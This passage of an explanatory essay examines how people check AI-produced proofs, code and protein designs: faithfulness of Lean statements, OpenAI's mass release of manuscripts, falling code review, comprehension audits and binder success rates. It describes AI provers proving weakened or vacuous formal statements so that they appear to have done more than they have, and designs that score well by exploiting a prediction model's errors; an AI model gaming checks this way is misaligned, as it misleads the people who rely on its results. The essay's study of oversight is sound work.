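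- Lean version: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that don't depend on F. The paper uses four extra derivatives of F and the Lean version uses five, so the Lean estimate is weaker. Both proofs break F into waves and add up their contributions. Undoing the derivative loses one power of the frequency, so four extra derivatives leave terms that shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, fast enough for the sum to be finite in two dimensions. The terms in the Lean proof shrink like the inverse fourth power, which requires the fifth derivative.

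The paper and the Lean proof differ more in one step of the argument that two solutions must coincide. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place. The Lean proof splits the integral differently and avoids a theorem that the paper cites. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare because the paper's bound can't be derived from the Lean one.

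After the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which step worried them, it took just over three minutes to describe each mismatch. The researchers then had to trace both arguments by hand, which they found slow and delicate.

They explicitly make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They ask only that the paper go through the same peer review as any other. That seems right, and the mismatches they found look harmless to the theorem. F has derivatives of every order, so a fifth is always available, and the Lean proof reaches the theorem without the paper's sharper four-derivative estimate. Anyone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the difference, but a mathematician who wants to reuse that estimate can't cite the Lean check as support for it.

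This situation will probably become more common. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written a proper explanation of it. Readers may then trust the explanation because Lean checked the proof, even though Lean did not check the explanation.

### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about how hard faithful translation can be. They compare the task with the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program.

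Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest whole number for which the equation x + y = n has no solution in whole numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, which is true of any number. But x = n and y = 0 always solve the equation, so no such n exists and r is undefined. Lean can still accept a translation of the remark, because its function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. In the translation, n is therefore 0 and r is 1, although the textbook's definitions don't give either a value.

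A faithful translator would have to find out whether n exists. Suppose it had a magic device that solved the halting problem. For n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, it could use the device to check whether a search for a solution would ever stop. It would eventually reach a suitable n if there is one, but otherwise it would keep checking forever without establishing that none exists. The theorem is that no method, even with such a device, gets every case right once the equations may have nine or more unknowns besides n. With more elaborate definitions, Bastounis and colleagues build even harder questions, and there is no limit to how hard these can get.

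The conclusion that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem is too strong for ordinary use. The theorem behind it concerns a translator that must answer correctly for every possible text. It does not rule out one that may answer "I can't tell". A translator could also put the doubtful assumption into the formal statement ("if such an n exists, then…") and leave readers to judge it, though it is debatable whether that is still a faithful translation.

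We also can't infer much about a particular case from the worst case. Programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop, although no program can decide this for every program. Similarly, people can examine the few lines that state the Riemann hypothesis and the definitions they use. The theorem gives no reason to prefer human translators either, since people have no known method that works in every case.

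### How well do people check short statements?

The *Formal Conjectures* collection, which held 7,559 statements by late 2026, has some of the best evidence on this. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics read each contribution. Contributors prove simple facts about new definitions to test whether they behave as intended. AI provers also regularly try to prove or disprove the statements, because a surprisingly easy success usually exposes a mistake.

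Contributors have corrected 291 unfaithful statements so far. About half misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out an assumption, and in about a third the formaliser had overlooked how Lean defines something, such as subtraction. Even so, when the maintainers audited a fixed set of 100 statements, none of them open problems, they found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still reasonable problems, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Weakened statements are the most dangerous for anyone relying on the proof, because an AI can prove one and appear to have done more than it has.

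Even after a proof, specialists can disagree about whether the checked statement means what the public is told. The AI system Aristotle produced a proof for number 124 on a public list of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, write that Aristotle exploited a version weaker than the one Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* acknowledges that the formal statement had an unintended extra assumption, but adds that Aristotle's proof did not need it.

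Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of Lean problems that developers use to measure how well AI models prove theorems. They ran automatic checkers over 13 released versions, which produced 4,833 findings. Most were warnings. For instance, a checker might flag a division where nothing rules out a zero denominator, because Lean sets 2/0 equal to 0. For 398 of the findings, the checkers also produced mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample or an impossible assumption. Half of these were in one collection, where the files assumed statements as axioms. The versions overlap heavily, so the totals do not give an error rate, but they show that collections many researchers use still contained unfaithful statements.

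One of the defects was a real counterpart of `pump_limit`. The problem concerned an endless word whose smallest period is N. The formal version assumed that the word did not repeat with any period below N, but its author forgot to exclude zero. Shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so every word trivially repeats with period 0 and none meets the assumption. The theorem was vacuous until the maintainers corrected it.

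AI can help with the reading but can't yet do it alone. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, a model OpenAI has since superseded, to compare formal statements with the originals. It found 91% of the known errors, but only about a quarter of the errors it reported were real, so a person still had to check each one.

Statements taken straight from an AI are often worse. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% had drifted in meaning. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites an earlier project in which 60.7% of the statements that Lean had accepted as well formed failed a check of meaning. The two figures come from different models and areas of mathematics, so they don't show a trend.

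In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Lean accepted the code, and other AI models did most of the checking of whether the Lean statements matched the textbooks. Meta's paper reported that the AI had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, went through that book and could not find a single statement without a fatal error.

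In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion that Rute (2025) opened on the Lean community's forum, Timothy Chow argued that it is much harder to match a lemma in somebody's preprint with its Lean version than to do so for a well-known conjecture. Many people have studied the conjecture and can agree on its formal statement in advance, whereas perhaps only the author and one referee will ever look at the lemma. Elliot Glazer added that the referee may not know what to check, and that the best advice was probably to consult a Lean expert.

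### Specifications for software

When programmers prove something about software, the statement they prove is a specification, a precise description of what the program should do. In April 2026 the Lean community was discussing lean-zip, a program that ten AI agents had written and verified. It compresses files in the widely used zlib format. Its main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

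That is a useful guarantee, but a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it too. The theorem does not cover how small the compressed file is, or how the program handles a file that its own compressor did not make. The project also has proofs about the compression format and its checksums, so users don't rely on this theorem alone. Still, a customer who heard that the program had been proved correct in Lean would probably assume that a malicious file couldn't crash it.

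kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of that assumption. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation from the code, so that they would not bias the search, and set a Claude agent to attack it. Over about 19 hours, the agent's tools ran the program more than 105 million times on distorted input. They found no memory errors in the verified code. They did find two bugs elsewhere:

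- **The archive reader**, which unpacks ZIP files, believed whatever size a file claimed to have. A 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
- **Lean's runtime**, the support code underneath every compiled Lean program, could reserve far too little memory. It added 24 bytes to the size requested, and for a number close to the largest the computer can store, the sum wrapped round to about 23. The program could then write far beyond the space it had reserved.

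The runtime is part of the trusted base, so the proofs assumed it was correct. The agents could have specified and verified the archive reader, but they hadn't. kirancodes.me compares this with a 2011 study in which Yang and colleagues tested C compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, on randomly generated code. One was CompCert, much of which had been proved correct by its developers. The study found bugs in its unverified front end and none in its verified optimisation stages. In both cases verification worked well on the parts it covered, but people who heard only that the program was "verified" could not have known which parts those were.

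### Who can read a specification?

Because the kernel has already checked the proof, people only need to read the specification, which takes far fewer readers than a proof as long as those AI now writes. The main theorem about lean-zip is four lines long, and two or three careful readers could work out what it guarantees in an afternoon, however long its proof is. They would also have to read the definitions it uses, since a problem can be hidden there, as the one in `pump_safe` is hidden in the definition of `Safe`. For a large system, this takes substantial work. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recall that the team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise its specification many times before it matched the behaviour they intended.

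A proof's reader has to follow why each step holds, while a specification's reader has to know how people will use the product and what could go wrong. Knowing that attackers also create ZIP files helps a reader see that lean-zip's proofs left out something important. A diabetes nurse would immediately reject a dose of 1,000 units but has no reason to know that Lean computes 10 − 1,000 as 0. A Lean programmer knows that but may not know whether 10 units is a safe limit for a small child.

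## What happens when proofs and code arrive faster than specialists can read them?

When AI output arrives faster than specialists can read it, people start to rely on work that nobody has read. This may do little harm in the case of a theorem, because a proof checker can establish that it is true without a human reader. Code is a harder case because companies rarely have a proof that their software does what they want, and the people who approved it may be unable to explain it when something breaks.

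### From nine readers to 722 manuscripts

In May 2026 mathematicians could still give an AI's result all the attention it needed. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while four points forming two equilateral triangles with sides of length 1 and a shared side give five. Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows faster than he conjectured.

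Outsiders had reason to be wary. The previous October, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had instead found existing solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

This time nine mathematicians vouched for the result under their own names. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) present a short version of the argument that they call "digested" and "human-verified". They also trace its crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to earlier work by human mathematicians. Other experts could check the short version, and anyone who couldn't follow it could rely on the reputations of the nine mathematicians.

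Nobody could do the same for the 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems that OpenAI put into a public repository on October 6. The company said that a single agent had produced almost every result from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Nine readers for each problem would mean 3,348 assignments.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model. The company claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The paper puts the computing cost of a typical result very roughly at $100 to $1,000, so checking a result probably costs more than producing it.

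The number of results with a Lean proof is uncertain. Leech and colleagues give 42% as a share of the problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a fierce attack on the release, count 162 machine-verified papers. That would be 22% of the manuscripts but 44% of the problems, so both figures probably count problems, and Kevin Buzzard's figure of 45% may too. The repository's own catalogue can't resolve the question because it is incomplete. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 of the more prominent problems with the help of AI and found Lean code missing from the catalogue for four of them.

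On 7 October, a day after releasing 722 mathematics manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two needed, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 9 October, it had also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions, as reported in 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). A spokesperson called this an iterative process, like that for any research manuscript. OpenAI had cautioned readers in the repository's introduction about results without Lean proofs, as Chen reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

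Seventeen corrections in 722 manuscripts is about 2%, but that counts only the mistakes found in the first few days. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision, so the theorems may be much more reliable than the manuscripts.

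A mistake in one manuscript can also invalidate others that rely on it, as the wrong sign did. One of the October papers is a 62-page argument that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The argument depends on two other manuscripts from the same release, which a referee has to check as well or take on trust.

### How long would it take to read them?

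Suppose that AI companies together publish 722 manuscripts every three months, or 2,888 a year. Suppose an expert needs two weeks to check one, and 500 mathematicians are able and willing to spend four weeks a year each on checking. These numbers are hypothetical, but they can show what the backlog depends on.

The 500 readers supply 2,000 expert-weeks a year, enough to check 1,000 manuscripts. The other 1,888 join a backlog that reaches 3,776 after two years. If the experts work through it in order, a manuscript that arrives then will wait almost four years. In general, if A manuscripts arrive each year, N experts each give h weeks a year, and a check takes w expert-weeks, the backlog grows by A − Nh/w manuscripts a year.

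The least certain of these numbers is w. Some evidence for it comes from First Proof, a test of AI systems on research mathematics. In the second round, four systems attempted ten problems, and 30 mathematicians met for two days to referee the answers, according to *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026). That is 60 person-days for at most 40 answers, or at least a day and a half each. Some answers took hours just to decipher.

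| How the experts check | Time per manuscript | Checked per year | Growth of backlog per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| They read every proof | Two weeks | 1,000 | 1,888 |
| 42% have Lean proofs, and for those they read only the formal statement | One day with Lean, two weeks without | About 1,600 | About 1,300 |
| They work at First Proof's pace | A day and a half | About 6,700 | None |
| Everything has a Lean proof, and they read only formal statements | One day | 10,000 | None |

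The backlog grows only if a manuscript takes more than about three and a half days to check. Some of the October manuscripts are 170 to 200 pages long, and probably no one could check one of those in less than a week. But whether the backlog grows depends heavily on the checking time we assume.

The calculation optimistically assumes that every expert can read every paper. Suppose 20 of every 722 manuscripts belong to a field with ten able readers. Those ten can check 20 a year between them, but 80 arrive. Even if specialists in another field have time to spare, they can't check the remaining 60.

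The number of willing readers may also fall. 金融界 reports that the day after the release, a campaign group of professional mathematicians said nobody had asked for this work and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, reposted the statement. If half of the 500 readers refused to take part, the remaining 250 could check only 500 manuscripts a year.

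Formal proofs, the solution suggested in the table's last row, clear only the first of several queues. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) uses the term "proof indigestion" for the effect of abundant AI proofs. Unverified proofs pile up first. Verified proofs then wait for someone to write them up readably, readable ones wait for volunteer referees, and published ones are too numerous for mathematicians to work into a definitive form. Lean speeds up verification, so it may make the later queues longer.

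### Is a proof that nobody understands a proof?

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read its proof, criticise it, simplify it and use it elsewhere. A new essay by DeMillo and Lipton applies that argument to the October release, which they call "industrial pollution". They object that a formal specification can be wrong, that checking the checker leads to an endless regress, and that an unreadable proof has no use.

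DeMillo and Lipton's example of a bad specification is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: corners − edges + faces = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Euler had no way to exclude such shapes, and mathematicians needed another century to say exactly which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton expect the formal statements of today's open problems to contain similar traps.

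*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) gives a reason why machines can't remove this problem entirely. To check mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question, somebody first has to formalise the question. Then somebody has to check that version, and so on until a person simply judges that the formal version means what people meant. That seems right, but Euler's formula also counts in favour of formal proof. For a kernel to accept his proof, Euler would have had to define "solid", and a working kernel would have rejected any proof of the formula under a definition that included the hollow cube.

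DeMillo and Lipton's regress argument is weaker. They say that anyone who accepts a Lean proof must trust the AI's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel, and they cite July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. But the kernel's check removes the need to trust the AI's reasoning. They blame the false disproof on shared blind spots, but the two checkers that accepted it had different bugs. They also count the withdrawn manuscripts against automated proof, although kernels catch mistakes such as a wrong sign that ruins an argument.

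A stronger concern is that a single undetected defect in a shared library could undermine everything built on it. A false theorem would be hard to slip in, since kernels can recheck the library's proofs. But if a definition doesn't mean what its name suggests, thousands of later results could depend on it without any kernel detecting the problem.

Their last objection would stand even if Lean never made a mistake. A proof checker reports only whether a proof is verified. That result can't help a graduate student see why the proof works or apply its method to another problem, and DeMillo and Lipton conclude that an unreadable proof "fails to function as a proof at all". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede similarly hold that a proof must be shareable and intelligible.

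*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) replies that the 1979 paper was right to call acceptance social but wrong about where the social process would lead. By 2026 mathematicians trusted the kernel to check proofs and were asking instead whether the formal statement was the right one. This reply works if the question is whether the theorem is true, but it gives the graduate student nothing to learn from. Some of the dispute is about whether a "proof" should provide assurance that a theorem is true or something a reader can learn from.

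Sometimes the explanation comes later. Nine people digested the unit distance disproof within weeks or months of the machine finding it. One manuscript in the October release sets a lower limit on the size of a certain kind of three-layer logic circuit. Xie has already taken a lemma from it and reports a proof of a similar limit for every fixed number of layers from three up, to appear in a separate paper. If that proof holds, it would be good evidence that such manuscripts can be a source of new ideas.

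But nobody has to explain a machine's proof. DeMillo and Lipton cite Tao's warning that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for more illuminating proofs of the same theorem. A mathematician who spends a year explaining a known result may get less credit than someone would have received for proving it first, though DeMillo and Lipton point out that the profession has often honoured illuminating second proofs.

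They would make the producer do more of the work. If a company's AI has solved an important problem, they say, the company should submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can explain the result and take questions from the floor. The Society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so a place on the programme doesn't certify the result. But a company that did this would have to find at least one person who understood the proof before asking for anyone else's time. That would reduce the number of manuscripts arriving in the calculation above, which may be easier than finding more experts.

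### Who needs only the truth?

Many people who rely on a theorem have no use for its proof. Another result in the October release is that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The proof is 199 pages long. One consequence is that some algorithms no longer need random choices to come with a guarantee, and a programmer who uses one of them needs to know only that the theorem is true. (The practical gain is nil, according to Leech and colleagues, because the random versions are already fast.)

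An official who wants to know how capable AI has become needs a valid proof and somebody who can say how hard the problem was and whether the solution was new. Weil's claim about the ten Erdős problems failed on novelty, which no proof checker tests.

People who have to change or explain something need someone who understands it. This applies to mathematicians who want to adapt a method and to a court that has to decide whether a company was careless. A regulator might approve an insulin pump based on a sound formal proof, and that proof may be enough as long as the pump is used as its specification assumes. But if a hospital reports that a patient received too much insulin, the regulator needs someone who can work out whether the software, the specification or the way the nurses used the pump was at fault.

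Most software is like the pump after the hospital's report. Engineers keep changing it, it runs into conditions nobody foresaw, and it seldom has a formal specification.

### Code that people approve without reading

AI already writes most of the new code at the largest AI companies, and staff there say people now read less of it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says that he barely looks at raw code any more and that colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world".

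Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. On the company's scale, an AI leads if it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the result. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on staff productivity and how often people correct agents, but none on how well anyone understands what the agents made.

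Outsiders can't inspect the companies' private code, so Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone normally reviews before they go into the shared code. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests.

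Forty-two accounts were classed separately as "fleet operators", which had at least 300 pull requests accepted in some quarter and probably relied on automation. Among the other regular contributors, the median increase in code submitted was 183%, so a typical contributor submitted almost three times as much as in early 2024. By the end of the study period, 17% of all pull requests carried traces of AI. The true share must be higher, because many people use AI without leaving a trace.

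| Human review of accepted pull requests | Early 2024 | October 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person other than the author, no AI detected | About 80% | About 80% |
| Reviewed, AI detected | None detected | Typically 8 percentage points lower |
| Reviewed, fleet operators | About 50% | Below 30% at the lowest |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, no AI detected | Baseline | 46% of the baseline by June 2026 |
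| Comments per 1,000 lines, AI detected | Same baseline | 36% of the baseline by June 2026 |

People were still opening most pull requests but made fewer comments per line. If contributors submit 2.8 times as much code and reviewers make 0.46 times as many comments per line, the total number of comments rises by only about 30%. For contributors with traces of AI use, whose output tripled, the total rises by less than 10%. These estimates are rough because they combine a median across people with a rate for all the code together. Still, reviewers seem to have about as much attention to give as before and to be spreading it over much more code.

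The study can't show that AI caused this. Comments also became rarer on code without traces of AI, though some of that code probably came from AI too. AI-written code may be wordier, in which case the same remarks about the same idea would yield fewer comments per line. The 8-point gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very busy accounts produce it. The fleet operators' fall is also smaller, to about 40%, among repositories that were active throughout. And the number of comments is a poor measure of understanding, since a reviewer can study a change carefully and find nothing wrong.

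AI may also reduce the number of people able to review. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not much faster on average. If the same happens over a whole career, N in the calculation above will shrink while A grows.

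### Examining the people instead of the code

Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors test whether anyone at the company understands the code, instead of trying to keep up with it themselves. Their comprehension audit resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. It covers a "contribution", such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained, and a contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes. Auditors question the people who directed the work and accepted its results, however much of it an AI did.

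An audit would proceed as follows:

1. Outside auditors with expert knowledge spend an extended period inside the company, learning its systems and following its projects.
2. They choose a contribution, either at random or because something suggests that nobody has looked at it closely, and study it without telling the team.
3. They call the team to a meeting at short notice, so that there is little time to cram. It might last ninety minutes.
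4. The team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer.
5. The auditors grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. The team can appeal to a review board, but any restrictions stay in force meanwhile.

Nobody has to know everything. For each important aspect, at least one person in the room must give an adequate answer, and the standard varies with the subject:

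| Required understanding | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the software behaves, and the process and decisions behind it |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inside of the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour, which no one in the industry can fully explain |

After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the team fixes the gap. A named executive is responsible for seeing that it does. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Individuals are not supposed to suffer for a poor grade, because staff who fear for their jobs will rehearse answers instead of admitting what they don't know.

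Random audits are attractive because a small sample can reveal a widespread problem. If a fraction p of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one. When only one in twenty would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90. The method is therefore good at detecting that a company no longer understands much of its own work, but much less good at finding a single dangerous component that nobody understands.

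The calculations also depend on auditors recognising failures, and nobody has tried this in practice. Bodkin and colleagues admit that their grading criteria are immature and suggest a pilot at a leading AI company. A bad grade in the pilot would not stop any work, so the pilot could show whether auditors agree on grades but not whether a company would hold back a product because its engineers did badly in an interview.

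The auditors would be scarce too. They need the same expertise as the engineers they examine, and the few organisations that could supply them mostly depend on AI companies for access. An audit takes far less expert time than reading all the code, but it still relies on the same small group of experts, who are already short of time.

Even an honest pass shows only that somebody at the company could explain the work on the day the auditors asked. A team may understand its design thoroughly and still be wrong about whether it is safe, or may explain the whole plan correctly and have missed a single harmful line that an AI agent added. A board would therefore still need other evidence that the work is any good.

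## Who can tell what a designed protein does?

Nobody can read a protein's design, or question its designer, and tell whether the protein works. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it can do. A design is a sequence of amino acids, written as a string of letters, that the designer expects to fold and act in a certain way. Many recent designs are binders, which are meant to stick to one target protein and nothing else. Pregnancy tests and most antibody drugs for cancer work by binding.

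A proof assistant can check that a theorem follows from axioms, but biologists cannot prove how a new protein will behave in a living body. The protein obeys the laws of physics, but nobody can calculate their effect precisely enough for a chain of amino acids surrounded by water, salts and thousands of other proteins. The evidence has to come from predictions, laboratory tests, animal studies and, for medicines, clinical trials.

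| Check | Who can perform it | Who can interpret it | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score from a structure-prediction model | Anyone who can rent suitable computer chips | Protein designers who know where the model tends to fail | Whether the real protein folds or binds |
| Expression test, which shows whether cells or cell extracts can make the protein | Contract laboratories and many university ones | Most biochemists | Whether the protein does anything |
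| Binding test | Laboratories with the instruments and a supply of the target | Specialists who can tell binding from a false signal | Whether the binding has a useful effect |
| Functional test in cells or animals | Laboratories that study the disease or the target | Biologists who know how well the test imitates the human body | Whether the protein is safe and effective in people |
| Repeat by another laboratory | Any equipped laboratory that has the sequence | The same specialists | Any mistake that both laboratories make |

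### The first filter is another AI

A designer can generate thousands of candidate proteins but can usually test only tens or hundreds, so designers first narrow them down with structure-prediction models such as AlphaFold2. These models predict a protein's shape from its sequence, or how two proteins fit together, and attach confidence scores to the prediction. One score, pLDDT, rates confidence in the local shape from 0 to 100. Another, PAE, estimates the error in one part's position relative to another.

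Designers often check a protein with the same model they used to design it. BindCraft, a popular design program, starts with a random sequence and repeatedly changes it to raise AlphaFold2's confidence that it fits the target. BindCraft also uses AlphaFold2 to validate the finished structures, according to the review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*. A design can score high because it is good or because it exploits a mistake in AlphaFold2, and a second AlphaFold2 score can't distinguish the two.

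Some researchers rely only on the scores. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) counts a binder as successful if its pLDDT is above 80, its PAE is below 10 and its predicted shape is within 0.2 nanometres of the intended one. The paper says these measures confirm "functional utility in practical scenarios". But a design can meet all three conditions before anyone has made the protein, and an outsider who read about the paper's "success rate" would probably assume that the protein had been made.

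*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that provides some of the best evidence on how much people can learn from the scores. People chose 16 target proteins and wrote general instructions, and two Claude models then made every design decision. Outside laboratories made and tested the designs. One target clumped together during the tests and gave no usable data, which left 1,320 designs against 15 targets. Of these, 354 (27%) bound to their targets.

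The scores helped to pick out the binders. They reached 0.52 on a measure of how well a ranking puts binders first, where a random order would average 0.31. But they were little help in predicting which targets Claude would fail on. None of the 90 designs for a bacterial protein called MBP bound to it, while 54 of 90 bound to VEGF-A, a protein that makes blood vessels grow. The median score was 0.72 for the VEGF-A designs and at most 0.70 for the MBP designs.

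A designer can also score a design with models that played no part in making it. Seven such predictors did slightly better than the first three on Claude's designs, reaching 0.57, perhaps because every design had already passed those three and so had similar scores on them. *ProtDBench* (2026) compared several predictors on an older set of laboratory results and found limited agreement about which designs bind. One predictor can therefore identify binders that another misses, but when they disagree, someone has to make and test the protein to find out which is right.

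### Reading a binding test

Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories that tested Claude's designs, describes how it makes a protein from its sequence and measures whether it binds to a target. Software translates the amino acids into DNA code, and machines assemble the DNA. Extracts from cells then use the DNA to build the protein. About 95% of Claude's designs reached this stage. The laboratory fixes the protein to a surface and washes the target over it at rising concentrations. If the two bind, the signal rises in a curve and falls when the washing stops.

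The other laboratory, Twist Bioscience, made the proteins in human cells and used a different version of the test. Neither laboratory saw the other's data or knew which model had designed which protein. Their results agreed for 1,099 (89%) of the 1,235 designs that both measured.

Judging the remaining cases takes a specialist. For one design against a Nipah virus protein, Twist Bioscience's fit passed its quality check, but the signal was a rectangular step that grew in proportion to the concentration, and the same step appeared with an unrelated protein. A specialist would take this pattern as a sign of a change in the liquid rather than binding, while a company director would have seen a binding strength that had passed quality control.

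Anthropic combined the two laboratories' results using a rule that it wrote after both had reported. A producer could choose such a rule to improve its score, but here the effect was small. The rule removed one of the 336 binders that Adaptyv Bio had counted and added 19 others. Anthropic also released the sequences and measurements, so others can repeat the tests or recount the binders.

Even the people who run a test can overstate its results. Adaptyv Bio wrote that Claude's success rate on an enzyme called 15-PGDH was more than three times the rate in the company's own database. One of Claude's 30 designs bound the enzyme, compared with one of 106 in an open competition. Shanehsazzadeh is right to treat these rates as statistically indistinguishable, because one fewer success would have reduced Claude's rate to zero. Adaptyv Bio sells such tests, so it benefits when AI protein design looks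 impressive.

### What the success rates count

Success rates have risen a great deal. They were generally below 1% with older methods, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. Recent rates vary widely. *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports high rates for binders against PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system, while *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) reports a much lower rate for proteins designed from a written description. *BoltzGen* counts the targets for which at least one design worked. The peer-reviewed *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* pools 11 studies of proteins that only had to fold properly on their own.

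| Designs | Number tested | Successes | Definition of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProteoCraft*, against PD-L1 | 35 | 29 (83%) | Binds the target |
| *ProteoCraft*, against IFNAR2 | 9, leaving out any that failed to express | 4 (44%) | Binds the target |
| *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* | 89 | 9 (10%) | Binds measurably |
| Claude's designs (Shanehsazzadeh) | 1,320 | 354 (27%) | Gives a signal that depends on concentration at one or both laboratories |
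| Open competition, RBX1 (Shanehsazzadeh) | 245 | 9 (4%) | Binds with a measurable strength |
| Open competition, Nipah virus protein (Shanehsazzadeh) | 666 | 69 (10%) | Binds with a measurable strength |
| *BoltzGen*, nanobodies | 9 targets, up to 15 designs each | 66% of targets | At least one design binds at nanomolar strength |
| *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* | 614 | 269 (44%) | Expresses, dissolves, stays single and has the right local structure |

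We can't use these figures to rank the methods. BoltzGen's 66% is the share of targets with at least one working design, about six out of nine. If the researchers tested 15 designs per target and only one worked for each of those six, the rate per design would be 6 in 135, or about 4%. The choice of target matters even more. Claude's rate ranged from 0 of 90 on MBP to 72 of 90 on TREM2, an immune receptor, so a company could truthfully advertise an 80% success rate by choosing the right target.

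### From binding to a useful effect

Binding can be far too weak to matter. Laboratories express its strength as K_D, the concentration at which the binder occupies half of the target molecules, so a lower K_D means tighter binding. If the binder is plentiful and its concentration is c, the fraction of the target that it occupies is:

c / (c + K_D)

Suppose a dose produces a concentration of 10 nanomolar (nM) in the blood. A binder with a K_D of 1 nM occupies 10/11 of the target, or 91%. A binder with a K_D of 100 nM occupies 9%, and one with a K_D of 1,000 nM occupies 1%. A laboratory may count all three as binders, but only the first could block most of the target at that dose.

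Claude's 1,320 designs show how quickly the number falls:

| Requirement | Designs that met it |
|---|---|
| Binds at all | 354 |
| K_D below 100 nM | 194 |
| K_D below 10 nM | 90 |
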